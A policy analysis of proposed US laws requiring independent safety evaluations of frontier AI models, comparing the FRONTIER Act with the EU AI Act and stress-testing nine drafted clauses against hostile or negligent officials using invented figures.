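The FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to report at least every six months rather than before each release, so a developer could receive a report in January, release a much more capable model in February and wait until July for the next report. The under secretary can shorten this gap by ordering an extra assessment at any time, including after a major change to a model, but isn't required to. The verifier must also report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, which helps only if the verifier learns about the new model in time. The developer must answer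 the verifier's recommendations in writing, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting them.

The standard is also hard to apply. A developer's safeguards are "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that one incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a verifier thinks a model will speed up drug research but also give terrorists some help, it has no common unit for comparing the two, and a court would struggle to show that its decision was wrong, whichever way it decided. The bill should at least name some results, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, that no expected benefit can excuse.

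Khan contrasts OpenAI's blueprint with a framework that Anthropic published eight days later. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft. This power would give a review force, but it would also invite abuse and a First Amendment lawsuit, because a court might treat a model's software or outputs as speech. The law would be more likely to survive if it set clear standards and short deadlines, allowed prompt appeal to a court and made the government prove its case.

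### Who hires the verifier

The bill is meant to prevent the kind of pressure that Boeing put on the employees who certified its aircraft. Verifiers would need a license and would have to show they are independent of the AI industry. They would send their reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to a finished report before the government saw it. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. GAO would report every year on whether verifiers are truly independent.

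But the developer still chooses which verifier to hire. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, so a verifier that loses one as a client over a harsh report loses about a fifth of its possible customers. The bill bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's results, but leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to regulation.

The simplest fix would be for the under secretary to assign each developer a verifier for a fixed term and collect the fee. In a comment on OpenAI's plan for private assessors, Khan suggests government testers, who could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch because there are so few labs. But government testers would also depend more on the president, so it may be safer to assign private verifiers and have a government office check their work.

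The under secretary is a weak point in either design. The secretary of commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no fixed term or minimum staff. It requires developers to pay fees, but only to cover the cost of a register of large developers.

### When the duties would begin

The bill requires the under secretary to issue regulations within 180 days. The Council on Environmental Quality never had such a duty under NEPA. The bill also requires public notice and comment for every regulation. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks within a year of the law's passage, even if the regulations are late.

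The independent assessments have no such protection. Developers must hire a verifier within a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, but the bill sets no deadline for granting a license. If the under secretary rejected every applicant, or nobody qualified, the duty would never begin, although the law requiring it would stay in force.

If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of August. If the under secretary then licensed the first verifier in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until September 2029. A legislature could avoid the delay by setting a fixed date and letting GAO or another outside body do the work if no licensed verifier were available.

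States could not fill the gap, because the bill does not delay its ban on state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, including disclosure, audits and incident reports. It is unclear whether the word "new" exempts laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Khan warns of the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint, under which Congress could block state laws years before the federal system works. The ban should take effect only when the first independent assessments are public.

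Undefined terms can cause delay too. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by listing four kinds of incident in its text, including theft of a model's weights. It gives developers 72 hours to report one.

### Fines and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act could fine a developer up to $1 million for each day it violates the reporting or assessment rules. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $125 million to deter a company from launching a month early. The maximum fine for one violation lasting 30 days is $30 million. The Risk Evaluation Act sets $1 million a day as the minimum, so the government could seek a fine large enough to cancel the gain from launching early.

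State attorneys general who opt in to receive reports can sue under the FRONTIER Act, which gives the law a second enforcer. But a federal suit over the same violations puts a state's suit on hold. A U.S. attorney general friendly to the defendant could sue first, settle for a small fine and leave the states with nothing to pursue. The bill should let a court continue a state's case if the federal suit isn't serious. It doesn't let private citizens sue over a missing report.

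The secretary of commerce would gain a separate power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a new written finding for each renewal. The company can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence, and can challenge a final order in federal court. The secretary must send every order to Congress within three days. A company that violates an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

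This is a large improvement on the export controls of June 2026. The bill would also make this process the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could get around that limit by giving a different reason. The bill doesn't require the secretary to publish a first order, and until a final order replaces it, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore keep its product off the market for six weeks with little public explanation. Publishing the first order, with any dangerous details removed, would make that harder.

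### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the two American bills. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing, and it can move the threshold as technology changes. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release them.

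Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, fifty times what the maximum would be under the FRONTIER Act for a single 30-day violation. Because the maximum rises with the company's revenue, legislators don't have to keep updating a dollar amount.

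The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions, were also due to apply from August 2026. European lawmakers postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They made this change openly, with a public text and new dates, so it wasn't hollowing out in the sense used for the privacy reviews. But it shows that a duty can be delayed when it depends on standards that somebody else has to finish. A minimum test in the law would have given companies something to apply in the meantime.

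The Act also shares a weakness with the American proposals. The Commission, which enforces it, is a political body that promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so it may hesitate to restrict a large American model for reasons unrelated to safety. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know how often it will use them.

### What the next Congress inherits

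The two bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could correct the text when they do.

The Congressional Research Service lists another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a House bill that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and another recent bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the problems it sees in the present system. The Center wants Congress to hold hearings on the Anthropic export controls and the GPT-5.6 launch, and says they should be a high priority for the next Congress if the current one doesn't hold them. It would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.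 The FRONTIER Act already contains most of the disclosure and court review provisions but has no procedure for such a vote.

Hearings could also give legislators evidence they don't yet have. Congress could ask how many models the government has reviewed under Order 14409, how long each review took, and whether any developer changed or delayed a release because of a review. Officials could answer these questions without revealing a classified test.

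## A worked example: drafting an AI evaluation mandate and testing it under a hostile administration

Suppose the next Congress considers a bill requiring an evaluation of every frontier model before release. The bill's sponsors can test the text before the vote by working out what officials who dislike the law could do with it.

### Nine clauses

1. Duty and trigger. No developer may release a covered model before its evaluation is complete. Release means the first use by anyone outside the team that builds and tests the model. Developers report every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and give it a short screening test. The law covers a model that scores above a published level on a listed danger, or well above the last version evaluated. Computing power only decides who must report, because developers can find ways to stay under any threshold.

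2. Tests. A new office in the Commerce Department sets the tests by regulation within 180 days, and each regulation stays in force until another replaces it. If no valid regulation exists, qualified testers spend 200 hours trying to get a version without safety filters to help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack. A procedure like this goes out of date more slowly than a named benchmark.

3. Exclusions and waivers. Each exclusion has limits that an outsider can check, and it expires after a year. Outside evaluators later test every excluded model that scored above the screening level, and the office must suspend the exclusion if more than one in 20 should have had a full evaluation. Officials can have three waivers active at once, each for up to 180 days and published before it takes effect. Numbers leave officials less to interpret than the vague limits that failed at Macondo.

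4. Sign-off. A career deputy signs every evaluation and every finding that a model needs none. A signature from anyone who builds, buys or uses the model is void. If the deputy leaves, the most senior career evaluator takes over. The clause covers screening as well as evaluations because Mobile Fortify avoided a new assessment at the screening stage.

5. Staff and outside evaluators. The office must employ one team of four evaluators for every eight evaluations a year. If it hasn't started a case within 60 days, the case goes to an outside evaluator drawn by lot and paid from developers' annual fees. The director has 14 days to overturn an outside finding and must publish the reasons. With a lottery, neither the developer nor the government can choose a friendly evaluator.

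6. Deadline. The office has ten days to name anything missing from a file, then 90 days to finish the evaluation. It takes cases in order of arrival. If it misses the deadline, the model waits, but the developer can ask a court to set a date. Officials therefore can't let models through by doing nothing.

7. Publication. The evaluation is complete only when the report is public, and the evaluator must say whether any redaction hides something important. If the office doesn't post the report, the developer may. GAO keeps its own copy of the public register. Officials therefore can't hold up a launch by refusing to publish.

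8. Enforcement. Releasing a model early costs $5 million a day, and federal agencies can't buy the model. A court must suspend it if the office, a state attorney general or an injured person sues. Anyone whom the office or developer refuses a copy of the report can sue for it. With several possible plaintiffs, enforcement doesn't depend on the Justice Department, which defended SAVE in court.

9. Power to stop a release. After a complete evaluation, the developer may release the model unless the office persuades a court that a result exceeds a limit already set by regulation. The office can order a stop of up to 30 days while the court decides. No official may use another law to keep a model from American users because of what it can do. The office needs some power over a dangerous model, but a judge should have the last word.

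Everything in these clauses is in the statute, so a president couldn't remove it by revoking an order, as happened to CEQ's rules.

### The choices most open to dispute

Clause 5 is the most expensive to set up. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies chose, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that people question the science and the evaluators' independence. A lottery addresses some of the doubts about independence, but it can't improve the tests.

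A lottery also needs enough evaluators to draw from, and hostile officials could refuse to license any, so the statute should name the first few. The federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists suggested for Order 14409 would be suitable because they already have secure facilities and technical staff. But they depend on government contracts, so Congress should add university and private evaluators as soon as it can.

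The director's power to overturn outside findings weakens the clause. Without that power, though, companies could argue in court that Congress had given government authority to a private body that no government official supervises.

Anthropic's (2026) policy framework also sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, but applies it only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. This financial test would spare small companies some paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so clause 1 omits it. Anthropic would have to obey any such law, so it has a stake in how the law is written.

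### Four years of neglect

In the first test, officials want the law to fail but don't have the votes to repeal it. They dismiss 40 percent of the evaluators, move the office, delegate the sign-off, widen the exclusions and stop publishing.

Something similar may already be happening to CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that staff have left and that the center has stopped publishing its research. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White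 House.

These changes don't prove bad intent. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. CAISI hasn't gone completely silent either. In late November it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But a hostile administration could make the same changes without a vote in Congress.

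The numbers in this example are invented. The new office starts with 20 evaluators in five teams of four. A team needs six weeks for one evaluation and finishes eight a year, so the office finishes 40. Developers submit 40 covered models a year, ten at the start of each quarter. If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the evaluators alone would cost $10 million a year, which is CAISSI's whole budget.

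Then eight evaluators leave and nobody replaces them. The remaining three teams each finish eight evaluations a year, which makes 24 a year and 96 in four years. Developers submit 160 models in that time, and the deadline rule determines what happens to the 64 that haven't been evaluated.

| If the office misses the 90-day deadline | Evaluated | Released without evaluation | Still waiting after four years |
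|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | 96 | 64 | 0 |
| The office gets one 90-day extension, then the developer may release | 96 | 54 | 10 |
| The model waits | 96 | 0 | 64 |
| The model waits, and two outside teams take the overflow | 156 | 0 | 4 |

Under the first rule, which comes from OpenAI's blueprint, the office finishes evaluating six of ten models each quarter, and developers release the other four without an evaluation.

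Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the first quarter the office would extend four cases. In the second it would finish those four and two new ones, and extend eight. In the third it could finish only six of those eight, so two models would go out without an evaluation. Four more would go out unevaluated in each of the remaining 13 quarters, for a total of 2 + (13 × 4) = 54. An extension works well for a temporary shortage, such as a busy month or a government shutdown, but does little about a permanent one.

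If models wait for review, one submitted after four years joins a queue of 64. At 24 reviews a year, that queue takes two years and eight months to clear.

Under clause 5, four cases a quarter go to outside evaluators, who finish them in the following quarter. Over 15 quarters, they complete 60 evaluations and the office completes 96, for a total of 156. The outside work requires two teams of four, and those eight people match the number who left the office. With only one outside team, the total would fall to 126, and 34 models would still be waiting.

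### How officials could hide the shortage

A queue is embarrassing, so officials would look for ways to shorten it. Suppose that in the second year they exclude any model "built on" one that the office has already evaluated. The exclusion covers 16 of the year's 40 models, leaving 24, which is exactly as many as three teams can handle. The office can then report that it evaluated every model that required evaluation, on time and with a smaller staff, although it evaluated only 60 percent of the models that Congress meant to cover.

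Under clause 3, outside evaluators audit the 16 models after release and find that many needed a full evaluation. Even if officials refuse to suspend the exclusion, it expires at the end of the year, and they have no evidence for renewing it. Without the audits and expiry dates, officials could use the exclusion for three years and let through 48 models. Of the 160 models, 140 get an evaluation before release, 16 get one afterward, and the last four are still being evaluated.

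Officials could also rush evaluations by spending 3.6 weeks on each model instead of six, which would let three teams get through all 40 models in the 3 × 48 = 144 weeks of evaluation time they have a year. This is the hardest move to stop, because every required test would have taken place, with no queue, no new exclusion and nothing for outside evaluators to take over. The minimum test would set a floor only if officials let the regulations lapse. The register should therefore show how many weeks each evaluation took, though it wouldn't show whether teams spent that time testing.

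### What happens to each clause

| Clause | What hostile officials do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty and trigger | Raise the screening level by regulation | Bends. They must publish their reasons, but courts may defer to them |
| Tests | Issue no regulations | Holds. The minimum test applies |
| Exclusions and waivers | Write a broad exclusion | Bends for a year, then recovers. The limit on waivers holds |
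| Sign-off | Let developers sign | Holds. The signature is void |
| Staff minimum | Leave eight posts empty | Only makes the damage visible |
| Outside evaluators | Overturn their findings or delay their pay | Bends |
| Deadline | Let cases pile up | Holds while outside evaluators have room |
| Publication | Stop posting reports | Holds. Developers post them in order to launch |
| Enforcement | Decline to sue | Bends. States can still sue, but some won't |
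| Power to stop a release | Never use it | Only makes the damage visible |

The sign-off clause is less secure than the table suggests. Officials can't let a developer sign, but they can keep reassigning deputies until they find one who will sign anything. Moving the office to the White House would make this easier, since the deputy would work alongside people who want quick approvals. Clause 4 slows the reassignments, and each one puts a new name in the register.

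The last row is the most serious. An evaluation could find that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer could release the model anyway if the office didn't go to court. Readers of the report would know about the danger, including people who wanted to exploit it. Congress could let state attorneys general bring these cases too, but that would give 50 more officials a way to attack a company they disliked, so there is a reasonable case for leaving that provision out.

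### Officials who use the review as a weapon

In the second test, a commerce secretary wants to punish a developer for criticizing the president. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models show how quickly the government can act against one company. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to impose them, and they covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department ended the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026).

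The department may have had good reasons. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not made the order public, so outsiders couldn't judge those reasons.

Under the nine clauses, a secretary could still cause a long delay by using every step to the full:

| Step | Longest delay | Running total |
|---|---|---|
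| The office names something missing from the file | 10 days | 10 days |
| The file waits for an office team | 60 days | 70 days |
| An outside evaluator tests the model | 42 days | 112 days |
| The director considers overturning the finding | 14 days | 126 days |
| The office stops the release while a court decides | 30 days | 156 days |

A favored rival might need only ten days for the file check and 42 for the evaluation, a total of 52, which is 104 days less than the developer needs. If a month's delay costs $50 million, as in the earlier example of a fine, the developer loses about $170 million without a court ruling against it. It would lose more if the director overturned the outside finding and the developer had to sue.

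Several clauses limit this. The office must take cases in order of arrival, so it can lawfully leave a file for 60 days only if it has a real queue, and the dates in the register would show whether it had one. The lottery stops the secretary from choosing a harsh evaluator. To issue a stop, the office must rely on a limit it set before it saw the model's results, and the stop ends after 30 days unless a judge upholds it.

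Anthropic recommends similar protections. Its framework suggests letting the agency act only through a lawsuit, only for listed violations, and by the same standard for every developer. It also suggests letting the agency impose a temporary emergency measure, which would end unless a court upheld it in time.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, has further protections worth copying. An emergency order must describe any fix that would remove the danger, and the secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift the order. The secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Without that rule, an official could renew a 30-day stop indefinitely and never have to win in court.

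The ban on using other laws is the weakest protection against a vindictive secretary. The June letter restricted access by foreigners, so officials could say it didn't keep the models from Americans, even though in effect it did. Congress could require the Commerce Department to publish any export order that covers a released model, and make the order lapse after 30 days unless a court upholds it. That would also slow legitimate orders. The department could withhold dangerous details but should have to disclose the order's existence and scope.

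Automatic release after a missed deadline would stop a vindictive official from doing harm through delay, but in the first test it released 64 models without an evaluation. Clauses 5 and 6 instead limit the harm from delay by letting outside evaluators take over the case and letting a court set a date.

### Warning signs

Journalists, legislators and companies could follow most of this from published figures. One bad number may have an innocent explanation. Khan notes, for example, that special hiring rules can speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap with industry, so an office could have empty posts even under officials who support it. Vacancies are more worrying when exclusions rise in the same year, as they do in the first test. The levels below are judgments based on the invented office, and a real office should set its own after a year or two of normal operation.

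| Warning sign | Where to find it | Healthy level | Cause for alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring models screened out | Register | Under 5% | 40% (16 of 40) |
| Reviews signed by a body that builds, buys or uses the model | Names in the register | None | Any |
| Reports public by the day of release | Dates in the register | All | Any missing |
| Active waivers | Published notices | None or one | Three for most of a year |
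| Vacant evaluator posts | Reports to Congress | Up to 10% (2 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Time spent on each evaluation | Register | About six weeks | Under four weeks |
| Difference between developers' median waits | Dates in the register | Under two weeks | Two months or more |
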